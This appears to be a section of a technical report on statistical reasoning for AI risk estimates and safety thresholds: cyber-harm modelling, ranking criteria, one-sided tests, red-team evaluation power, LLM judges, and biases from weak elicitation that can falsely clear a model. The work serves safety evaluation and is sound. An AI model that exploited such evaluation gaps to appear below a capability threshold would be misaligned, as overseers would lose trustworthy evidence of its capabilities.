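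The choice of method also affects the estimate. When Anterola and colleagues multiply assumed probabilities for each phase of a network takeover, they get a success rate of 0.084 rather than 0.6, which would reduce the total to about 52 billion. They leave this sevenfold discrepancy as an open question.

The largest source of uncertainty they quantify is the baseline, the yearly cost of cybercrime without AI. They take its central value of 500 billion dollars from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a technical report from the research organization GovAI that has not been formally peer reviewed. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* divides this total into about 200 billion in direct losses to individuals, 200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and 100 billion in additional defense spending. Surveying more victims would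 reduce only the sampling error in the first two parts. All the results scale with the baseline, so across its 90% interval of 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars, the estimate for public access ranges from 13.6 to 135.8 billion.

### Combining ranges by simulation

Anterola and colleagues change only one input, the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller method, in which every input has a range. For each input, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The analyst fits a probability distribution to these answers. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value for each input from its distribution, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of the results form a 90% range for the harm.

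Suppose the best estimates are 1,000 attempts a year, a 10 percent chance of success and 1 million dollars of harm per success, so the central estimate of annual harm is 100 million dollars. Each input's 90% range runs from a third of its best estimate to three times that estimate. Multiplying the three low ends and the three high ends gives a range of 3.7 million to 2.7 billion dollars. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the simulated 90% range is only 15 to 670 million dollars, because all three inputs are rarely at the same extreme.

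The wide range would be right if the errors always moved together, as they might if one mistaken belief about attackers' skill affected all three inputs. How the errors are related also changes the mean, which is about $195 million if they are independent and about $740 million if they are fully shared. The analyst therefore has to judge this relationship as well as each input.

Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by taking all the inputs in each draw from the same expert, so that someone pessimistic about one step can remain pessimistic about the others. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. These experts gave estimates for only one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies, which required 50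 judgements from each of them. For the other eight kinds, Barrett and colleagues used a language model to simulate five different experts.

Where both kinds of estimate were available, the human experts expected much larger increases in harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. A range from either group alone would not have shown this disagreement. The human experts' distribution was also so skewed that its mean lay above the upper quartile of the simulated values. In the invented example with fully shared errors, the mean, about 390 million dollars, is also above the upper quartile.

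Skewed ranges can reverse a ranking unexpectedly. For two kinds of attack, Barrett and colleagues' simulation gave lower expected harm with current AI than without it. They attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges, which tended to be narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline. The distribution they fit to quantities has a mean of $(a + 4m + b)/6$, where $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the range and $m$ is the most likely value. An input with ends of 1 and 21 and a most likely value of 2 has a mean of 5. An input with ends of 1.5 and 5 and a most likely value of 2.5 has a mean of only 2.75, despite its higher most likely value, because its range has no long upper tail.

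### Shared causes in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Murray and colleagues use one to combine the steps of an attack. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps with a probability of 0.9, while the rest pass each step with a probability of 0.1. A network with attacker skill as a common cause of both steps gives the correct probability that an attack succeeds, which is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.41. Each step has an overall success rate of 0.5, so multiplying the two rates would give 0.25. That is too low because the attackers who pass the first step are mostly the skilled ones, who are likely to pass the second.

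In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose such networks as a basis for thresholds. They object that many developers' cyber thresholds depend only on capability tests or narrow threat scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. Their networks would combine benchmark scores and red-team results (from testers who try to misuse a model) with information about attackers and defenses. Analysts would update the probabilities as evidence arrived. They illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold.

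The main advantage of a network for ranking is that an analyst can run two options through it and record the difference between them in each draw. But the links and most of the probabilities are still judgements. In Barrett and colleagues' networks, for instance, each step depends only on the previous step and a benchmark score, which keeps the number of expert questions manageable but leaves out other connections.

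### When shared assumptions settle the ranking

To compare ways of releasing a model, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm under public access by an exposure factor for each one. With half the exposure, the harm would be about 34 billion dollars a year at the central baseline, and between about 7 and 68 billion across the baseline's 90% interval. The range for public access is about 14 to 136 billion, so the two ranges overlap heavily.

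Yet the restricted release is half as harmful as public access at every baseline cost of cybercrime. If cybercrime costs 100 billion dollars a year, the restricted release causes 6.8 billion dollars of harm and public access causes 13.6 billion. If it costs 1 trillion, the figures are 67.9 and 135.8 billion. The restricted release could cause 68 billion dollars of harm while public access caused only 14 billion only if cybercrime cost both 1 trillion and 100 billion dollars at once. Both options share the same baseline, so it cancels out of the comparison, as the difficulty of shared questions does in a paired comparison of test scores. An analyst who wrongly drew a separate baseline for each option would find only about a 76 percent probability that the restricted release was less harmful, if the interval represents a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale.

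This certainty depends on the exposure factor, which is itself a guess. If the factor had a 90% range of 0.2 to 1.25 instead of being exactly 0.5, the probability that the restricted release was less harmful would be about 89%, whatever the baseline. Anterola and colleagues' own factor for open weights, which anyone can download and modify, is exactly 2 for every type of attacker, and they cite no measurement for it. Their estimates for open weights are therefore always twice those for public access.

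A ranking is more secure if it doesn't depend on how the harm divides among types of attack. For an API with safety filters, Anterola and colleagues' factors range from 0.60 for the least skilled attackers to 0.45 for the most skilled. All are below 1, so filtered access is ranked as less harmful than public access for any mix of attackers. If filters reduced phishing but increased attacks by experts, the ranking would depend on the mix, which Anterola and colleagues chose so that the parts would add up to 500 billion dollars.

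Estimates that share assumptions can't always be ranked clearly. In the same calculation, a model with GPT-5.5's result, taken as 2 completions in 10, causes 55.9 billion dollars of harm. The 12 billion dollar difference from Mythos Preview depends on the two models' completion rates, because the assumptions about phishing and common malware are the same for both and cancel out. At the central baseline, the 95% interval for the difference in completion rates (−0.02 to 0.67) corresponds to a difference in harm of −0.6 to 20 billion dollars, so sampling error again leaves the ranking uncertain.

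### Verdicts against the one-billion-dollar reference

Anterola and colleagues also compare each release condition with a reference of 1 billion dollars a year, adapted from the damage figure in California's SB 53. Their estimates of yearly harm, in billions of dollars, are:

| Release condition | Baseline 100 | Baseline 500 | Baseline 1,000 | Against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 | Above throughout |
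| Public API | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 | Above throughout |
| API with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 | Above throughout |
| API for vetted customers | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 | Below throughout |
| Internal use only | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | Below throughout |

None of the verdicts changes with the baseline, but some are more secure than others. Even at the lowest baseline, public access would fall below the reference only if the other assumptions overstated the harm by a factor of more than 13. Anterola and colleagues also tested the case in which better defenses cancel all the added phishing, fraud and common ransomware. Harm of $18.25 billion a year would then remain at the central baseline, and about $3.7 billion at the lowest.

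The conclusion about vetted customers is weaker. At the highest baseline, it would change if the exposure factors were 1.6 times too low. These factors are unaudited and range from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for the most skilled. Anterola and colleagues therefore call the result calibration-sensitive and treat it as a target that an auditor would have to check. At the central baseline, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level for the estimate to stay below the reference.

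Even the secure verdicts need careful reading, because 1 billion dollars is only 0.2 percent of a 500 billion dollar baseline and almost any assumed increase in cybercrime exceeds it. A model with no completed runs would exceed it by a factor of about 50, so the comparison can't separate unusually dangerous models from ordinary ones. The trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose for the cyber range avoids this problem because it uses completed runs instead of dollars. SB 53's figure also applies to a single incident, while the estimates add up a year of mostly small crimes, so an annual total above 1 billion dollars does not mean that any one incident would reach the legal figure.

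### Criteria for ranking uncertain harms

When no shared assumption determines the ranking, the analyst has to choose a criterion. The examples below give yearly harm in millions of dollars, and in each, option A ranks as more harmful than option B.

| Criterion | A is more harmful if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher mean | its expected harm is larger | A: 10% chance of 1,000, otherwise 0 (mean 100). B: always 80 |
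| Higher probability of exceeding the line | it is more likely to cause harm above a chosen amount | Line at 500. A exceeds it with probability 0.3, B with 0.2 |
| Stochastic dominance | it is at least as likely to exceed every possible line, and more likely to exceed some | A: 100, 300 or 500, equally likely. B: 50, 200 or 500, equally likely |
| Interval dominance | its lowest plausible harm is above B's highest | A: 300 to 500. B: 50 to 200 |
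| Higher mean under every distribution, the comparison behind maximality | its expected harm is larger on every set of probabilities under consideration | One expert: A 20, B 10. Another expert: A 200, B 100 |

Interval dominance, where one option's lowest value exceeds the other's highest, is the most demanding criterion. If the ranges include every possible value, it implies stochastic dominance, which implies a higher mean. In Anterola and colleagues' figures, public access has interval dominance over access for vetted customers across the baseline's interval, because the lowest estimate for public access, 13.6 billion dollars, is more than 20 times the highest estimate for vetted customers.

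The last criterion comes from the theory of imprecise probabilities, in which an analyst works with a set of distributions because the evidence doesn't justify choosing one. Murray and colleagues cite Peter Walley's 1991 book on this approach and note that it represents interval-valued beliefs cleanly but can require heavy computation. An option is maximal if no alternative is better under every distribution in the set, and several options may be maximal. In the table's example, the ranges of expected harm overlap, from 20 to 200 for A and from 10 to 100 for B, so interval dominance doesn't rank them. But both experts expect A to cause twice as much harm as B, so only B is maximal for someone who wants less harm. The same reasoning applies to the comparison between public access and a release with half the exposure, with possible baselines in place of experts.

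### Frequent damage and rare catastrophe

The criteria can also give opposite rankings. Suppose release A is equally likely to cause 150, 200 or 250 million dollars of harm in a year. Release B has a 98 percent chance of causing 50 million dollars of harm and a 2 percent chance of causing 20 billion.

| Measure of yearly harm | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 200 million | 50 million |
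| Central 95% range | 150 to 250 million | 50 million at both ends |
| Mean | 200 million | 449 million |
| Probability of more than 100 million | 100% | 2% |
| Probability of more than 1 billion | 0% | 2% |

B's 95% range lies entirely below A's, but it leaves out B's catastrophe, which accounts for 400 of the 449 million dollars in B's mean. A chart of the two ranges would make A look clearly worse, even though ranges that don't overlap don't show which mean is higher when harm has a long upper tail. Neither release stochastically dominates the other, because A is more likely to exceed 100 million dollars and B is more likely to exceed 1 billion.

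The mean suits a government or insurer that bears the losses from many such decisions and can survive the worst of them. If a threshold is meant to prevent catastrophes with losses above 1 billion dollars, the probability of exceeding that amount is more relevant, and B is the greater concern. The median is more useful for planning how many staff are needed to handle incidents in a typical year, and A needs more staff. Stochastic dominance suits decisions made by people who weigh catastrophes differently, since anyone who prefers less harm can accept its ranking. Interval dominance works as a first screen when people trust the ends of the ranges but not the probabilities inside them.

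Maximality is most useful when experts disagree about the probability of the catastrophe. If their estimates run from 0.1 to 3 percent, B's mean runs from about 70 to about 650 million dollars. A's mean of 200 million lies within this range, so both releases are maximal. The two means are equal when the probability is about 0.75 percent, so further research should try to establish whether the true probability is above or below that. If this can't be established, the choice depends on how much each possible mistake would cost.

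Computer worms, programs that spread between machines by themselves, are a real example of a similar problem. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers a future in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the exploits that the most damaging worms need. It uses historical cases, a risk model and a pilot survey to estimate that the added damage from data-destroying worms would plausibly be billions of dollars a year. It also asks experts for the probability of at least one attack costing 10 billion dollars or more, which an annual average would not show.

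Analysts who report such a probability need to specify whether it refers to expected or actual harm. Barrett and colleagues' simulated range describes uncertainty about expected yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. If everyone agreed on the probabilities for release B, its expected harm would be fixed at 449 million dollars, so the probability that expected harm exceeds 1 billion would be zero. The probability that actual harm exceeds 1 billion in a year would still be 2 percent. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability for actual harm. They suggest modeling extreme losses separately, because experts find the size and likelihood of such losses hard to judge intuitively.

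### Whether wide ranges permit any ranking

A skeptic could object that ranges this wide can't support a ranking by any criterion. Raman and colleagues give this objection some support when they warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give only a very broad plausible range. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers also lack specific guidance on how to present risk estimates that are useful for decisions and still show the uncertainty. The paper cautions against settling too early on simplified scores, partly because one risk may involve a family of interacting scenarios.

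Two estimates can still be ranked when their ranges are wide. For example, a tenfold uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime doesn't affect whether halving exposure reduces harm. An estimate with a wide range can also be compared with a fixed threshold if the whole range lies on one side of it. Where the ranges do prevent a ranking, Murray and colleagues argue that a quantitative model can still show which input contributes most to the uncertainty, so researchers know what to study next. Raman and colleagues themselves recommend setting thresholds with margins of safety to allow for uncertain estimates, which would make little sense if the estimates were useless.

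The objection is much stronger when the estimates share few assumptions. If one team estimates the harm from a model's cyber capabilities and another estimates the harm from its biological capabilities, their errors are unlikely to cancel. Even within one method, replacing human experts with a language model changed some estimates more than tenfold. Anterola and colleagues decline to calculate expected casualties for biological misuse because they consider the evidence too thin, so readers can use their work to rank ways of releasing a model by cyber harm, but not to tell whether the model's cyber or biological risk is greater.

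## Testing one estimate against a fixed threshold

Since a fixed threshold has no sampling error, checking whether a 95% interval contains it amounts to a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the interval contains the threshold, the estimate does not show whether the true value is above or below it.

Most safety decisions require only a one-sided test. To rule out a capability, a developer has to show that the true rate is below the threshold, which takes only an upper bound. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the true rate at which a result at least as low as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. It equals the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval, which allows 5% error on each side.

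### A rate of 0.18 against a limit of 0.25

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) illustrate statistical reasoning in safety cases with a system whose estimated risk score is 0.18. The system is accepted for deployment because its score is below the organization's threshold of 0.25. They call for confidence intervals elsewhere in the paper, but for this example they give neither an interval nor the number of tests.

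If the score is the share of tests the system fails, whether 0.18 is low enough depends on how many tests there were.

| Tests | Failures | Upper bound, shortcut method | Upper bound, exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.24 | 0.255 |
| 200 | 36 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The shortcut adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. With 50 tests, neither method rules out a failure rate of 0.25, and with 200 tests both do. With 100 tests, only the shortcut does. An analyst who picked the method after seeing the data could therefore determine whether the system passes, so the test plan should name the method in advance.

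The 100-test result is still fairly good evidence that the true failure rate is below 0.25. With a flat prior, the probability of that is about 94 percent. But a developer who had promised 95 percent confidence would need more tests. If the true rate is 0.18, 100 tests have only a 46 percent chance of showing by the exact method that it is below 0.25. About 220 tests would raise that chance to 80 percent.

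### The null hypothesis and the burden of proof

A tester keeps the null hypothesis unless the data are strong enough to reject it, so the choice of null hypothesis determines the result when the data are inconclusive. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, compares the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, and the evidence needed for rejection to a burden of proof. An auditor can presume that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, or presume that it doesn't.

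With 18 failures in 100 tests and a threshold of 0.25, the auditor's conclusion depends on the null hypothesis. Under "unsafe until shown safe", the null hypothesis is that the true failure rate is at least 0.25. A system with a rate of exactly 0.25 would fail 18 or fewer tests with a probability of 0.063. This is above the significance level of 0.05, so the auditor does not reject the null hypothesis and treats the system as unsafe. Under "safe until shown unsafe", the null hypothesis is that the rate is at most 0.25. A system with a rate of exactly 0.25 would fail 18 or more tests with a probability of 0.96, so the auditor does not reject this hypothesis either and treats the system as safe.

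The presumption settles the matter for every count in the middle column below, which uses exact one-sided tests at the 5 percent level.

| Tests | Failures that show a rate below 0.25 | Failures that show neither | Failures that show a rate above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none possible | 0 to 5 | 6 or more |
| 50 | 7 or fewer | 8 to 18 | 19 or more |
| 100 | 17 or fewer | 18 to 32 | 33 or more |
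| 400 | 85 or fewer | 86 to 114 | 115 or more |

Passing ten out of ten tests can't show that a system's failure rate is below 0.25, because a system with a failure rate of 0.25 would pass all ten about 5.6 percent of the time. Under a presumption of safety, a system that failed 18 of 50 tests, or 36 percent, would still count as safe.

As with equivalence tests, the burden of proof affects how much evidence a company wants to produce. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to the paper, the law calls for "statistically significant" audits without specifying a null hypothesis. An employer gains by releasing as little data as possible if auditors presume compliance, but has a reason to supply enough data to overturn the presumption if they presume non-compliance.

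The law's wording creates a second problem if the audit presumes compliance. A significance test can't confirm its null hypothesis, so an employer whose tool complies might never finish if they kept collecting data until the audit became significant. Reversing the null hypothesis solves this, because the audit can then produce significant evidence of compliance.

No statistical rule determines which presumption should be the null hypothesis. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes that the null typically represents the status quo and gives "an AI model is not reliable" as an example. That example fits a new model that nobody has approved, but for a model that millions of people already use, one could equally call continued use the status quo. The choice depends on which mistake would be worse, so a safety framework should state the choice explicitly.

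### What zero successes can rule out

If a model fails every attempt at a dangerous task, the one-sided upper bound is the rate $p$ at which a clean record would have a probability of 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For ten attempts, $p$ is about 0.26. (The earlier figure of 0.31 for the same result is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5 percent on that side.) For larger samples, the bound is close to $3/n$. Solving the formula for $n$ gives the number of clean attempts a tester needs.

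| To show that the rate is below | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11 |
| 0.10 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

Anterola and colleagues don't meet this standard in their table of results from The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack. They report a success probability of "< 0.05" for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which each completed 0 of 10 attempts, and for Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 0 of 15. The one-sided 95 percent upper bounds are 0.26 for ten attempts and 0.18 for fifteen. A model with a true success rate of 0.05 would fail all ten attempts 60 percent of the time, and all fifteen 46 percent of the time.

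The true rates may well be below 0.05. The models completed only 11 to 16 of the 32 steps on average, which suggests they weren't close to finishing. But inferring a low rate of completed attacks from partial progress requires a model of how the two are related, and the count of completed runs doesn't provide one.

A test that requires 59 attempts without a success can also fail safe models. A model with a true rate of 0.005, a tenth of the limit, would succeed at least once in about a quarter of such tests. A tester can make this less likely by planning a larger test that allows some successes. With 93 attempts and at most one success, the upper bound is again just below 0.05. A model with a true rate of 0.01 would pass this test 76 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the 59-attempt test.

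Rare harms need far more tests than common ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning no harmful outputs, should change a tester's beliefs. She compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output at a given rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. Her main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. If the two rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a clean result divides the odds in favor of the higher rate by almost 14. If they are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, it divides the odds by only 1.3, which is hardly any evidence for the lower rate.

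Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim to know which harms are this rare, because nobody has measured the rates well.

An alternative is to use tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. In an illustrative example from Kaur, skilled testers get harmful output from an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and from an acceptable model 10 percent of the time. A single failed attempt by these testers then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. At a harm rate of 0.1 percent, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to reduce the odds by the same factor. If the testers succeeded 90 percent of the time with both kinds of model, a failed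 attempt would not change the odds. This approach is difficult to apply because testers rarely know either percentage.

### A trigger that fires at one success

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for cyber capabilities that all developers would share. A model would need enhanced safeguards once its completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. The tests would use fixed software, 100 million tokens per attempt and a preregistered number of attempts. They don't want the result to depend on "a single noisy draw", so they require the lower end of the exact Clopper–Pearson interval to be above zero.

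Requiring the lower end of the interval to be above zero doesn't work as intended. The lower end is zero after no completions and above zero after any number of them. One completion in ten attempts gives a lower end of 0.0025, and one in a thousand gives 0.000025. The trigger therefore fires at the first completion, even if that completion was luck. A model with a true completion rate of 0.05 would set it off in 40 percent of ten-attempt tests.

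To guard against lucky completions, the trigger could fire only when the lower end of the 95% interval is above 0.05. That would require at least 3 completions in 10 attempts, or 7 in 50. The table gives the chance that the trigger fires under each rule.

| True completion rate | At least 1 of 10 | At least 3 of 10 | At least 7 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 1% | 1% |
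| 0.10 | 65% | 7% | 23% |
| 0.20 | 89% | 32% | 90% |
| 0.30 | 97% | 62% | above 99% |

With ten attempts, a model at 0.05 almost never sets off the stricter trigger, but a model at 0.20 fails to set it off about two times in three. Using fifty attempts largely prevents these misses. Among the models that AISI and CAISI tested, Kimi K3, with 1 completion in 10, would set off the original trigger but not the stricter one. GPT-5.5 would set off the stricter trigger with AISI's count of 3, but not with the count of 1 in OpenAI's system card. Both checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview would set off both triggers.

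Anterola and colleagues considered a cut-off such as 0.05 and rejected it. No model released before 2026 had completed the range, so they see the first completion as a real change in capability, and they argue that a threshold of zero is harder to dispute than a number that has to be justified. This is a reasonable argument for acting on a single completion, but the rule would then be clearer as "at least one completion in ten attempts", without the confidence bound. The number of attempts also needs justifying, because it determines how strict the rule is. A model with a true completion rate of 0.01 would trigger the rule 10 percent of the time with ten attempts and 39 percent of the time with fifty, so a developer who wants to avoid triggering it has a reason to run fewer attempts.

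Both versions require evidence of danger before safeguards apply. A more cautious developer could apply safeguards unless the upper bound is below 0.05. The 59 attempts without a success needed to show this would cost around 5,000 dollars at AISI's price of about 85 dollars for a full run of Claude Opus 4.6. No model in AISI's published tests has had that many attempts, so this rule would require safeguards for all of them.

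For biological risks, Anterola and colleagues reverse the burden of proof. They sketch a threshold that would require safeguards if the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in attackers' success were above a set ratio, such as 2. A 10 percent probability of exceeding that ratio would therefore be enough. They say this threshold can't be applied yet because nobody has collected the expert estimates it needs. They don't explain why their two proposals treat uncertainty in opposite ways.

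### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect judge

The counts so far are reliable only if the tester knows which attempts succeeded. This is usually clear on a cyber range, but somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Human labels are expensive, so developers often use another language model as the judge. It misses some harmful answers and wrongly flags some harmless ones, and these errors can change whether the tested model appears to meet the threshold. Suppose the judge catches 70 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. If 30 percent of a model's answers are harmful, the judge will flag only 24.5 percent of all its answers, and the model will appear to meet a limit of 25 percent.

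*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that corrects for such errors. The null hypothesis is that the true failure rate is at or above the limit $\alpha$, so the model is presumed unsafe until shown safe. People and the judge label the same small set of answers, which gives estimates of the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of acceptable answers it flags. The judge alone then labels a much larger set.

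For a model whose failure rate is exactly $\alpha$, the expected share of flagged answers is

$$\alpha' = FPR + (TPR - FPR)\,\alpha.$$

This adjusted limit replaces the original one. To certify the model, the tester needs the share of flagged answers to be below $\alpha'$ by a margin that allows for sampling error. At the 5 percent level, the cut-off is

$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \frac{\alpha^2\,TPR(1-TPR)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,FPR(1-FPR)}{n_0}}.$$

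Here $n_J$ is the number of answers that only the judge labels, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of failures and acceptable answers in the human-labeled set. The first term under the square root is the sampling error in the large set. The other two are the variance correction, which accounts for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

Feng and colleagues simulate a limit of 0.25 with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. In an invented example with those settings, people find 18 failures among the 100 answers, and the judge flags 17 of them as well as 4 of the 82 acceptable answers. The TPR is then 0.944, the FPR is 0.049 and the adjusted limit is 0.273. Subtracting the margin of 0.038 gives a cut-off of 0.235. If the judge flags 2,100 of the 10,000 answers, or 0.21, the model passes. Correcting the 0.21 for the judge's errors gives an estimated failure rate of 0.18, the same as in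 the human labels. The model would not pass the exact test on those 100 labels alone.

About 96 percent of the variance in this example comes from estimating the judge's error rates. Using a million judge labels instead of 10,000 would raise the cut-off only from 0.235 to 0.236. If the tester knew the error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 0.265. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate these rates the "oracle gap" and recommend more human labels to narrow it.

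The extra judge labels don't always help. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when their test has more power than human labels alone, and the good judge in the example easily meets it. A judge that caught 80 percent of failures and wrongly flagged 20 percent of acceptable answers would not meet it, so a tester who already had the 100 human labels would do better to use those labels alone.

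The experiments covered toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers, using small open models. The rate of false certifications stayed at about the intended 5 percent, and when the judge was reliable, the test had more power than one using human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference, an existing method that uses human labels to correct an average of automated labels, usually had even more power. Feng and colleagues criticize it for treating the judge as a black box, which doesn't help a tester understand or choose a judge.

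Feng and colleagues say in their abstract that their method controls false certifications in finite samples, but their theorem allows an additional error that disappears only as the numbers of labels grow. With only 18 human-labeled failures in their example, this error may be too large to ignore. If the failure rate were near a limit of 1 percent, 100 human labels would contain about one failure, which is too few to estimate how often the judge misses failures. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation can fail for rare events and suggest exact bounds instead. They also warn against choosing the judge with the same labels later used to measure its errors.

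### Thresholds that are themselves estimates

Some thresholds come from measurements and have their own errors. A common example is a human baseline, where a system is acceptable if it fails no more often than people do. The test then compares two estimates, so its standard error must include the uncertainty in the baseline.

Suppose the limit of 0.25 in the first example was the failure rate of human staff, measured as 25 failures in 100 cases. The AI system's 18 failures in 100 are 7 percentage points lower, but the difference has a standard error of 5.8 points and a one-sided p-value of 0.11. Even if more testing established the AI system's rate as exactly 0.18, the p-value would still be about 0.053 because of the error in the human baseline, so someone would have to measure more human work as well.

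Lee and colleagues describe a pilot system for evaluating government tenders in which an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, the AI and human pair was inconsistent in 2.8 percent of decisions, compared with 3.0 percent for two humans. The acceptance threshold was 5 percent. They first give the difference between the pairs, −0.2 percentage points, but later compare the 2.8 percent itself with the threshold, which is a separate test.

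If the 5 percent is a limit on the AI and human pair's own rate, the estimate straddles it, because five or six inconsistent decisions in 200 give an upper bound of 5.2 or 5.8 percent. If it is the margin by which the new pair's rate may exceed that of two humans, the system passes, because the upper bound for the difference is about 2.6 points even without pairing the results by tender. But a 5-point margin would also accept a rate of almost 8 percent where two humans have 3 percent, which is too large an increase to fit a strict reading of "no worse".

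Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI research that relies entirely on comparing estimates. A model crosses it if it causes AI progress to be at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organization Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The recent rate is the gain in score between two of a company's leading models, divided by the time between their releases. The baseline rate is the slope of a trend fitted to earlier models.

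They apply this to Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 161, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 scored 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. For the baseline, they use two models instead of a fitted trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 16 points more than Claude 3 Opus, released 357 days before it, a rate of 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, so they conclude that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. Measuring from Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days before Mythos Preview, gives a ratio of 3.29, but their rule requires a longer period.

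Neither ratio has an interval, and Anterola and colleagues estimated all four scores from a PDF with some imprecision. If the errors in the scores are independent and equally large, the interval for the 2.66 ratio depends on the size of those errors as follows.

| Standard error of each score (points) | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 to 3.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 to 6.1 |

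The conclusion holds for standard errors up to about 2.4 points. Mythos Preview would have had to gain 30 points instead of 16 to reach a ratio of 5, so a small error in the scores would not have changed the conclusion. A future model with a ratio of 4 or 6 would be much harder to classify.

A baseline fitted to many models would be less noisy than one fitted to two. Anterola and colleagues suggest using either 2024 alone or 2018 to 2024. The longer period would give a more precise trend. But if progress had already sped up by 2024, it would also give a lower trend, making the threshold easier to cross.

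Regulators could also remove the baseline's sampling error from the comparison by writing a fixed number into the rule. If the limit were 82 points a year, about five times the baseline of 16.4, the conclusion about Mythos Preview would hold for standard errors up to about 5 points. The baseline might still misstate the historical trend, but that error would no longer affect whether a model had exceeded the limit.

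## Errors that the interval leaves out

A test can also be biased, meaning that its results are wrong in the same direction every time. The bias is the gap between the result that unlimited repeats of the test would give and the value that matters for the decision. Running more trials shrinks the sampling error but not the bias, so a narrow interval can lie entirely on the wrong side of a threshold.

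Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete a dangerous task in at least 40 percent of attempts. With good prompting, a model would succeed in 45 percent of attempts, but the testers prompt it badly and it succeeds in only 30 percent. After about 900 attempts, they report a success rate of 0.30 ± 0.03. The whole interval is below the threshold, although the model's real ability is above it.

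More attempts make this mistake more likely. The table gives the chance that the testers clear the model if they require an exact one-sided 95% upper bound below 0.40.

| Attempts | Chance of a false clearance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 900 | above 99% |

With ten attempts, the testers would usually find the result inconclusive. With 900, they would almost always clear a model that needs safeguards. The typical total error is $\sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + SE^2}$, which is 0.151 with 900 attempts and still 0.150 with 10,000.

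If two models' scores are biased by the same amount, the bias cancels when testers rank the models, as shared assumptions do. But it remains when testers compare a score with a fixed threshold, because the threshold doesn't contain the same error.

### Weak elicitation and small budgets

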